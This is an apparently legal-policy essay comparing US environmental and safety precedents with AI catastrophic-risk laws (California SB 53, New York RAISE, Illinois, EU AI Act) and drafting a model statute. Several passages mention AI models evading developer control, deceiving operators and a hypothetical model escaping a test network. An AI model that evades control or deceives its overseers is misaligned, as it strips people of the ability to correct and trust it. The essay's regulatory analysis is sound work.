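EPA explained those limits by pointing to the severity of the health effects, the number of people affected and the certainty of the science. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (1999), a D.C. Circuit panel held 2–1 that this explanation left EPA with more power than the Constitution allows. Judges Williams and Ginsburg thought the factors were sensible but found no principle for deciding how much harm is too much. Both pollutants carry some risk at any concentration above zero, so the same factors could justify any limit from zero up to just below the concentrations in the 1952 London fog that killed thousands of people. The two judges compared EPA to someone who is told to pick "big guys" and says he will consider height and weight but never names a cutoff. They did not strike down the statute, but sent the rules back so that EPA could adopt a principle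 to limit its own power.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001). Justice Scalia wrote that an agency cannot cure an unconstitutional delegation by restraining itself, because choosing the restraint would itself exercise the power Congress was not allowed to give away. The delegation therefore had to be judged by the statute's words alone. He read "requisite" to mean "sufficient, but not more than necessary", so EPA may set a limit neither stricter nor looser than public health requires. The Court held that this was enough of an intelligible principle. In 1991 it had upheld a similar provision that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a drug when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Scalia accepted that Congress must give substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole economy, but wrote that the Court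 had never required a statute to specify how much harm is too much.

This resolves the constitutional objection but not the practical one. If fine particles do some harm at 12 micrograms, less at 10 and still less at 9, "not more than necessary" does not determine which limit to set. Under *Whitman*, Congress may leave that judgment of degree to the agency.

The Court also held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets an air quality standard. Industry had argued that the words "adequate" and "requisite" allowed EPA to do so. Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and found it implausible that Congress would use such "modest words" to grant so important a power.

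Justice Breyer agreed that EPA could not consider cost, but he disagreed with the presumption behind the ruling. He thought courts should usually read a regulatory statute's silence as permitting an agency to weigh cost, so he relied instead on the history of the Clean Air Act, which Congress had designed to force industry to develop cleaner technology. He also explained why the ban on considering cost need not lead to a limit of zero. EPA may consider the public's ordinary tolerance of a particular risk, since some risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", a phrase he took from Judge Bork. It may also consider whether a rule would do more harm to health than good. Breyer pointed out that preindustrial society was not very healthy, so a standard that required a return to the Stone Age would not be "requisite to protect the public health". He wrote only for himself, but his opinion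 is the fullest answer any justice has given to the fear that a margin of safety could be widened without limit.

### A word that brings cost back in

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), Scalia reached the opposite result on cost under another section of the same act. Congress had told EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA found that it was and said cost was irrelevant to the finding. It later estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, which was 1,600 to 2,400 times the $4 million to $6 million in annual benefits it could quantify from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves.

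Scalia, writing for five justices, held that EPA could not find such a regulation "appropriate" without considering its cost, though he did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis. EPA had also estimated that the same equipment would remove enough fine particles to bring total benefits to at least $37 billion a year. It had not relied on those benefits in its finding, and the Court did not decide whether it could have. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that EPA had considered cost later, when it set the emission limits.

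The two decisions are consistent because the provisions direct EPA to consider different things. Section 109 specifies public health, and a court will not add cost to it. Because the word "appropriate" is not tied to a particular factor, a court is likely to assume that it covers the disadvantages of acting as well as the advantages. An agency that may act on uncertain evidence but must also weigh cost has a harder task, because it has to compare an uncertain benefit with a fairly definite expense.

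### Clear authorization for major decisions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear congressional authorization for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned EPA's 2015 plan for existing power plants. The plan set limits that the industry could meet only by producing less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. EPA had previously based such limits on ways of making each plant run more cleanly. It projected that under the plan, coal's share of electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. As authority, EPA cited its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction". Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, thought this phrase far too vague to let EPA decide how the country should generate its electricity.

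The dispute was about the kind of measure EPA had chosen, and the Court did not address how certain EPA had to be that carbon dioxide is dangerous. Similarly, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked an emergency rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests. OSHA may issue emergency standards against a "grave danger" at work. The majority reasoned that people face the disease everywhere, and that OSHA had never used its power over workplaces for a general public health measure. It did not deny that the disease was grave.

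Suppose an agency may restrict any product that "may endanger" health, and has used this power for forty years to limit particular ingredients. If it then ordered an industry to stop making the product and switch to another, it would probably need clearer authorization, even if the evidence of danger were equally good. The doctrine therefore threatens a precautionary mandate mainly when an agency uses it against a new kind of hazard or with a new kind of remedy. EPA's 2025 proposal to withdraw its greenhouse gas finding invoked the doctrine for that reason. Section 109 is much safer, since EPA has been setting numerical limits on outdoor air pollution since 1971 and Congress plainly told it to.

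### Who decides what the words mean?

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and they may consider the agency's view but don't have to accept it.

Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave a decision to the agency. A court must then work out the limits of that delegation and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Several of the examples in his footnotes come from safety law. One is a nuclear statute on defects that could create "a substantial safety hazard", as the NRC's regulations define it. Another is a water pollution provision that applies whenever, "in the judgment of" the EPA Administrator,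 discharges would interfere with water quality. He also listed the "appropriate and necessary" provision from *Michigan*, so a phrase can give an agency discretion and still require it to consider cost.

Suppose a statute lets an agency ban a chemical that poses "a serious risk", and the agency bans one with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 50,000. A judge may decide for herself whether that risk is serious, and the agency loses if she thinks it is not. If the statute adds the words "in the judgment of the agency", she should ask only whether a reasonable agency could consider the risk serious and whether this one explained its decision.

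Express wording may not always stop courts from interpreting a standard themselves. The chemicals law applies when EPA "determines" that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and "determines" is close to "judgment". Yet in *East Fork* the Fifth Circuit treated "unreasonable risk" as a legal standard for judges to interpret. One defense of the distinction is that EPA determines whether a chemical meets the standard, while the court decides what the standard is. But a judge could say the same about "requisite to protect the public health", and courts may not all draw the line in the same place.

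### How much may Congress hand over?

A drafter who wants judges to respect an agency's choices will want to give it as much discretion as possible, but the nondelegation doctrine limits how much Congress can give. After *Whitman*, the best-known test of that limit for a safety statute was *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su* (2023). An Ohio contractor argued that Congress had given OSHA unlimited power by letting it issue any safety standard that is "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The benzene case had depended on the same phrase. The Sixth Circuit upheld the provision by two votes to one, reasoning that the Supreme Court had approved equally broad delegations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch voted to hear it, and Thomas wrote that the provision might be the broadest grant of power to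 any agency.

The Court then rejected a nondelegation challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to raise enough for "sufficient" support, without setting a rate or a maximum. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, much as Scalia had read "requisite". She asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. The challengers wanted a numerical cap, but she pointed out that a cap of several trillion dollars would satisfy their test without restraining the agency.

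This helps statutes that tell an agency to provide as much protection as a purpose requires, since it confirms that a qualitative limit can be enough. Three justices dissented and would have required far more from Congress. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* had already eased much of his concern about broad delegations. His reasoning suggests that the Court may prefer to limit agencies by reading their statutes narrowly rather than by striking the statutes down. Justice Rehnquist's lone vote to strike down part of the workplace act in the benzene case remains the exception.

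### *Kentucky* and the word "judgment"

Most of these doctrines came up in *Kentucky*, the June 2026 decision that upheld EPA's reduction of the fine particle limit from 12 to 9 micrograms. The new limit is just below the lowest average in the key studies. EPA asked the court to cancel the rule on November 24, 2025, according to a timeline by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The law firm Mitchell Williams quotes EPA's request that the court do so before February 7, 2026, EPA's deadline for designating the areas that violate the new limit. EPA had earlier told the judges it intended to write a replacement rule, but it now called any future rulemaking "irrelevant".

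All three judges refused. Judge Ginsburg, who had voted in 1999 to hold EPA's use of section 109 unconstitutional, wrote the opinion. The D.C. Circuit applied *Loper Bright* in two ways. It used its "independent judgment" to decide whether EPA had authority to revise the limit early, and so gave no weight to EPA's confession that it had lacked that authority. On the choice of 9, it held that section 109 "expressly delegates" the decision to the Administrator's "judgment", and that judges must respect the delegation and not substitute their own view. It cited *Whitman* as authority that the delegation is constitutional.

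The court gave this respect to the judgment in the 2024 rule. A new Administrator who disagrees can justify a different number through rulemaking, but he cannot have the old one canceled by telling a court that he has changed his mind about the law. In this case, the end of deference protected an environmental rule from the agency that had issued it, though many people had expected the change to weaken such rules. EPA might have lost even under *Chevron*, because courts rarely deferred to a position that an agency first took during litigation.

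The word "judgment" explains only part of the decision, because the D.C. Circuit also relied on its older practice of giving "an extreme degree of deference" to an agency's evaluation of scientific data, which applies whether or not a statute contains that word. EPA also had a strong record. Only two members of the advisory committee had served in both reviews, and one of them had supported 12 in the earlier review but found it inadequate after seeing the newer evidence. The delegation mattered most in deciding how far below the evidence of harm to set a "requisite" limit, which science could not settle.

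The challengers tried several arguments to avoid *Whitman*. The states quoted Breyer's remark that the act does not require EPA to drive industry "over the brink of ruin", and argued that his opinion allowed EPA to consider cost. The judges replied that a concurrence does not bind them and that Breyer had agreed that EPA may not consider cost. They also rejected an argument that EPA must consider whether areas can attain the limit, because Congress had dealt with that problem by letting EPA relax enforcement in particular places. In a footnote, the panel wrote that *Whitman* foreclosed the argument that section 109 is unconstitutional without a role for cost, though the challengers had preserved it for the Supreme Court.

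### The petitions to the Supreme Court

The industry groups and the 25 states filed separate petitions. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, the states ask whether EPA may revise an air quality standard without a "thorough review" merely because it acts before the five-year deadline. They also ask whether the act bars EPA from considering cost and feasibility when deciding whether to revise a standard early.

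On the first question, the states argue that the duty to conduct a thorough review is more specific than the general power to revise in section 109(b), so the duty should control. They also say that the science had changed little, since EPA had looked at only two new studies based on air monitors, and only one of them reported an average below 12. EPA acknowledged many of the same uncertainties as in 2020 but decided "to place less weight" on them. The states see this as a political change that a full review would have restrained. They may be right that the change was political, but an Administrator is also free to weigh uncertainty differently after a full review. EPA also gave weight to studies that combine monitors with computer models, which it considered an advance, and the D.C. Circuit deferred to its scientific judgment.

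Both petitions also raise a procedural complaint under the *Chenery* doctrine, which allows a court to uphold an agency's action only on grounds the agency itself gave. The states write that EPA "never invoked" section 109(b) as its authority for an early revision, and that a judge first suggested it at oral argument. This seems overstated, because the D.C. Circuit quoted EPA's 2024 responses to comments, in which EPA wrote that it understood section 109(b) "to authorize the Administrator to revise" the standards. The states have a better argument against the panel's further holding that *Chenery* does not apply to questions of statutory interpretation, because they can cite an earlier decision of the same court that points the other way.

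The constitutional argument takes up about two pages. The Kentucky Attorney General contends that if EPA may revise a limit whenever it likes, without a full review and without looking at cost, nothing meaningful restrains it, and a future Administrator who believed that no amount of fine particles is safe could set the limit at zero. The states quote *Consumers' Research* for the rule that Congress must give more guidance when an action will "affect the entire national economy", and *West Virginia* for the idea that Congress would want to make such "basic and consequential tradeoffs" itself. They ask the Court to read the act narrowly to avoid the constitutional doubt, as four justices did in the benzene case. They do not directly ask it to strike down section 109.

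The problem with this argument is that it has little to do with timing. EPA applies the same test, "requisite to protect the public health", whether it acts after four years or five, and *Whitman* upheld that test with cost excluded. An Administrator who chose zero would have to show that zero is not more than necessary, and every adviser in 2024 thought a limit of at least 8 would be enough. But the states make a fair point that this check has been weak. They say the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tighter health standard for lack of evidence. If the Supreme Court shares that concern, it could narrow *Whitman* without overruling it.

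The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* raises nearly the same two questions as the states' petition but has no separate section on the Constitution. The Chamber stresses that EPA had never revised an air quality standard without a thorough review. Its second question is whether EPA must consider cost before an early revision, while the states ask whether the act bars EPA from doing so. The Court could rule for the states and against the Chamber on this question by holding that EPA may consider cost but doesn't have to.

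The Supreme Court had apparently not acted on either petition by late November 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed its case as pending. By then EPA had filed a brief supporting the industry petitioners, leaving the health and environmental groups and the states that intervened to defend the rule. Ten outside briefs supported the petition or accompanied it, including one from Andrew Wheeler, who as Administrator had kept the limit at 12 in 2020. The limit of 9 remains in force. The Kentucky Attorney General notes that a federal court in California has ordered EPA to decide by February 6, 2027, which areas violate it.

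If the challengers win on the first question, early revisions would be slower but the margin of safety would stay the same. The second question could matter more. Suppose the current limit is 12 and EPA concludes that 9 is requisite to protect health. *Whitman* would still bar EPA from considering cost when it chooses a new limit. But if EPA may consider cost in deciding whether to revise at all, it could leave the limit at 12 because 9 is too expensive, at least until the next five-year review.

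## How do existing AI laws describe the risk they address?

Most of the statutes in the earlier cases let a public body ban, limit or license something dangerous. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence instead require the largest AI companies to publish how they manage the risk and to report on it, but let the companies choose the level of safety. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

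### One definition in three states

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the nation. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model "will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to," over 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

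- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost exactly the same words.

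SB 53 requires both a certain amount of harm and certain kinds of conduct, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. If a model gave thousands of people bad medical advice and 60 of them died, one at a time, that would not be a catastrophe under these laws, even if the deaths were predictable. A nerve gas attack that seriously injured 51 people would count if a model had given the attackers expert-level help.

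The definition sets no minimum probability. A harm can be foreseeable even if it has never happened, and by listing three kinds of conduct, the legislatures suggested they already foresaw those dangers. "Material" is harder to interpret. In securities law, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If state courts borrow that test, a "material risk" will be close to what Judge Wright meant by danger in *Ethyl*. But they could instead require a substantial probability, however severe the harm.

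Suppose a developer's experts put the chance that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million. The expected number of deaths is then between 100 and 0.1, and the definition doesn't specify which end of the range to use. The developer chooses first, because it conducts the assessment. All three laws prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about the risk, but they excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly and reasonably adopts the low estimate is therefore probably safe from a penalty for misleading the public.

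California's legislature mentioned "reasonable precaution" only in the opening findings of SB 53, where it also wrote that "there is concern" about what advanced models might do. Because legislators vote on findings, findings carry more weight than the committee report that the National Marine Fisheries Service relied on in the whale case, but they impose no duty. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally, which may help the state in a close case.

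### Whose level of safety?

A company's duties under these laws depend on how much computing power it used and, for most duties, on whether it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. No official has to find that a model is dangerous before the laws apply, so the states avoid the kind of dispute that EPA had over "endanger" and OSHA had over "significant risk".

They avoid it partly by not requiring any particular amount of protection. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, and must follow that framework. One company might promise not to release a model that could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Another might promise only to review the test results before deciding. If both released such a model, the first would break the law and the second might not. A company can change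 its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A detailed promise gives opponents more to enforce, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council's guidance did in the MetLife case. Public scrutiny may still lead companies to make detailed promises. The laws do not mention cost, so a developer may consider it when deciding how much protection to promise.

Public bodies have limited powers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of safety incidents and summaries of companies' risk assessments for internal use of their models. It can make rules accepting federal incident-reporting requirements in place of the state's own. The state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of covered models and companies, but only the legislature can adopt them.

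New York has given somewhat more power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which may make rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office would have a weak legal basis for setting a maximum acceptable risk under its general power to "implement" the act. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

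From January 1, 2027, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Although the requirement resembles a license, neither law lets officials reject a statement because they consider the model unsafe.

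Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can catch a developer that breaks its promises, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether keeping them would make the model safe enough.

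Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million per violation in California. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones.

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York and Illinois acts take effect a year later, although Illinois developers do not need a framework until 2028. No court appears to have interpreted the shared definition yet. A whistleblower could bring the first case. California lets certain employees sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by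 clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This is the main place where SB 53 shifts the burden of proof, and it concerns retaliation rather than the safety of a model.

### The bans that legislatures dropped

Both California and New York had considered stronger measures. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

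The attorney general would have enforced SB 1047 in court, so judges would have had to decide what makes a risk unreasonable. Like the trial judge in *Reserve Mining*, they would have heard competing experts without an agency's finding to review. Congress used the same phrase, "unreasonable risk," in the chemicals law without defining it, and the Fifth Circuit's recent reading of it suggests that a judge might have demanded a good deal of evidence.

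The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A strict reading of those words could have excluded many unlikely disasters, much as Ethyl Corporation wanted EPA to exclude improbable harms from lead.

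Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's language (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The final law defines the risk in more precautionary terms but drops the provision that would have stopped a company from creating that risk.

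### Testing and licensing bills in Congress

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent body should license advanced AI models. Their more modest Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Like the state laws, the act would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the department would not first have to find that a system was dangerous.

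The program would test for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by a system to deceive its operators. The department would estimate how likely such incidents are and recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. But the bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet. A company that cooperated with the tests could apparently deploy a model that did badly in them, unless Congress later legislated otherwise. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

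The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bill introduced in December 2024, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before companies deployed them. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the models.

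"Reasonably foreseeable" is close to the Clean Air Act's "may reasonably be anticipated". The definition is much broader than the American ones because it sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. The act separately defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is the same idea as Judge Wright's, and it has the same gap when nobody knows the probability.

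The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate this, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

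Developers of designated models must evaluate them and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. Under Article 93, the Commission may request further mitigation if its own evaluation of a model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

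| | The three state laws | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | computing power and, for most duties, revenue | high-impact capabilities, presumed from computing power, or a Commission decision |
| How much protection | what the company's framework promises | mitigation by the company, and more if the Commission requires it |
| Cost | not mentioned | limits the Commission through the general rule that measures must be proportionate |
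| Who decides | the company | the company first, then the Commission |
| Who must prove what | the attorney general must prove a violation | the company must rebut the presumption; the Commission must substantiate its concern before requesting extra mitigation |

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a company to mitigate a risk or withdraw a model yet, and no court appears to have interpreted the definition.

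### What European courts require before a precaution

If a company challenges such an order, the EU's courts will probably rely on their past cases on the precautionary principle. EU treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but the courts also apply it to health and safety. They can therefore uphold a precautionary measure even when the law behind it does not mention precaution. The D.C. Circuit refused to do this in the right whale case.

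The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals low doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines useless. Nobody had conclusively shown this, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, still withdrew the drug's authorization in 1998. Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

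The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act before science has fully demonstrated a risk if the available scientific data adequately support the concern, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture. Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, and political authorities then decide how much risk is acceptable. They may depart from the experts' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

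The EU's highest court took a similar approach in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021). In 2013 the Commission had restricted three insecticides, two of them Bayer's, after the EU's food safety agency identified risks to bees and gaps in the data. Bayer argued that the Commission needed a fuller assessment. The court answered that an exhaustive assessment cannot be required when scientific uncertainty is the reason for precaution.

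The European Commission must still consider the effects of its precautionary measures. In *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018), a lower EU court canceled most of the Commission's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The same objection would probably fail against an American air quality standard, because cost is irrelevant to setting one.

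### Is an AI catastrophe "purely hypothetical"?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe, but that does not seem enough for a company to dismiss the whole category as conjecture. In *Pfizer* the court accepted an inference from laboratory findings and from what scientists knew about related antibiotics, without requiring proof that the feared harm had occurred. If the Commission's testers found that a model escaped from a closed test network in 3 of 100 attempts, they would have data supporting a concern about loss of control, even if they could not estimate how often it would escape in ordinary use.

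An order would be much harder to defend if the Commission had only a theoretical argument that sufficiently capable models will try to escape, and its own tests had found no sign of it. Many of the worst scenarios fall between these cases. Experts may agree that a disaster is plausible and point to some related behavior in experiments, but disagree about whether the experiments resemble real use. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission must explain why its evidence is relevant, but it does not have to settle the disagreement first.

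Article 93 is stricter than the general test in one respect, because the Commission must evaluate the model before it can request mitigation on the basis of a systemic risk. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Nearly the same words made cost relevant in *Michigan v. EPA*, and European courts would probably reach a similar result through proportionality, by asking whether a milder measure would be enough.

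By signing a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognized a role for the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. The code does not bind a court, but having signed it may weaken a company's argument that the Commission must wait for a complete assessment.

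## How could an AI statute be worded so that courts accept action on uncertain catastrophic risk?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals that go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government testers inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards.

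If any of these proposals passed, a company would probably sue over the first order to hold back a model, and the judges would look for the limits Congress had set on the power to issue such orders. The invented provision below gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce, as the proposals do, and reuses phrases that courts have already accepted.

### Models and measures

> *Coverage.* This section applies to AI models that exceed a capability level the Secretary sets for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, or evading human control. The Secretary may require testing, protection against theft, safeguards against misuse, limits on who may use a capability, and a delay or halt in release or internal use.

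The main threat to this clause is *West Virginia v. EPA*, where the Supreme Court refused to read a vague phrase as authorizing a new kind of measure. That argument is much harder to make against a list that includes "halt". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that no agency has the power to license models today, so Congress would have to grant it. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* objects that the doctrine would severely restrict an agency that Congress had expressly told to deal with AI's changing problems. The objection is fair, because a list protects only the measures on it. The drafters of the SAFE AI Act seem to have anticipated this problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, their text expressly mentions "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", a measure that judges would be unlikely to find in a general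 power over safety.

*Loper Bright* supports letting the Secretary set the capability levels, because the Court accepted that Congress may let an agency define a term. Tech Policy Press's *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* warns that judges may otherwise define loose terms such as "foundation models". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cautions that companies unsure whether a rule covers them will either overcomply or break it by accident. Congress could name the dangers in the statute and leave the test scores to a regulation. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a score fixed by Congress would soon be out of date.

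### The trigger

> *Trigger.* The Secretary shall require safeguards when, in the Secretary's judgment, a covered model may reasonably be anticipated to contribute to a catastrophe, meaning an event or connected chain of events that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That judgment includes deciding how much risk is too much.

"May reasonably be anticipated" comes from the Clean Air Act, where Congress adopted it to endorse *Ethyl*. "In the Secretary's judgment" is the kind of express delegation that the D.C. Circuit respected in *Kentucky*. The last sentence responds to *East Fork*, in which the Fifth Circuit decided for itself what "unreasonable risk" means even though the statute required EPA to "determine" it. Under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Secretary's judgment must still concern danger, not whether regulation is good policy.

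Several proposals use the stricter word "imminent". The original FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent" danger on roughly the scale of California's definition, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In *Reserve Mining*, the Eighth Circuit treated "imminent and substantial endangerment" as more demanding than "endangering" alone. Requiring imminent danger suits an emergency order, which takes effect before the company has had a full hearing. But if that were the only trigger, the Secretary would have to wait until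 the danger was close, and by then people might have copied the model.

### Probability, severity and doubt

> *Weighing.* The Secretary shall weigh the severity of a harm together with its probability, counting everyone the event could hurt. The graver the harm, the lower the probability needed to justify action. The Secretary need not find that harm is more likely than not.

> *Uncertainty.* Lack of conclusive evidence is no reason to decline or postpone a decision. The Secretary shall publish a best estimate and the range that qualified experts find credible, and may act on the more protective end of that range. If no estimate is possible, the Secretary may act on test results, incidents or established science that make the harm plausible, but not on conjecture.

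The weighing clause writes Judge Wright's account of danger from *Ethyl* into the statute. The obvious threat to the clause is the benzene plurality's "more likely than not" burden, but the plurality took that burden from an ordinary rule about who must justify a regulation, which Congress can change.

The uncertainty clause is a response to *Maine Lobstermen*, in which Judge Ginsburg refused to let an agency favor the whale unless the statute said so. The clause separates the scientific estimate from the decision to be cautious. It also covers risks that nobody can estimate, which Ginsburg would otherwise have told the agency to disregard. *Massachusetts* supports the clause's first sentence, since "residual uncertainty" did not excuse EPA from deciding. The acid rain case is a problem for it, because the D.C. Circuit accepted there that EPA had no reasoned way to choose between very different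 limits. The clause gives the Secretary a way to choose by permitting use of the protective end of the range.

This matters more when the range of estimates is wide. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000 for each of 10 million people, which means 250 to 500 victims. Most regulators would do the same thing at either figure. Estimates for an AI catastrophe can differ a thousandfold, so the choice of figure may decide the case.

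### The margin of safety

> *Margin.* Safeguards shall provide an adequate margin of safety against dangers that are unknown or in dispute. The Secretary may provide this margin by lowering a capability level, assuming attackers more skilled than the testers, or requiring a second safeguard in case one fails. The Secretary shall identify which choices provide the margin.

*Lead Industries* let EPA choose where to apply its margin of safety as long as it explained the choice. The opinion also extended the margin to disputed harms, and the words "or in dispute" give that extension a basis in the statute's text. The requirement to identify the margin responds to the Eleventh Circuit, which threw out OSHA's 428 workplace limits partly because OSHA had applied safety factors without defending their size. The requirement also helps a court notice when several cautious assumptions have accumulated.

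The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms defined in the June 2026 House discussion draft. Judge Bork left the word "acceptable" undefined in the vinyl chloride case, and a statute that uses it should at least name who decides what is acceptable.

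### Cost and trivial risks

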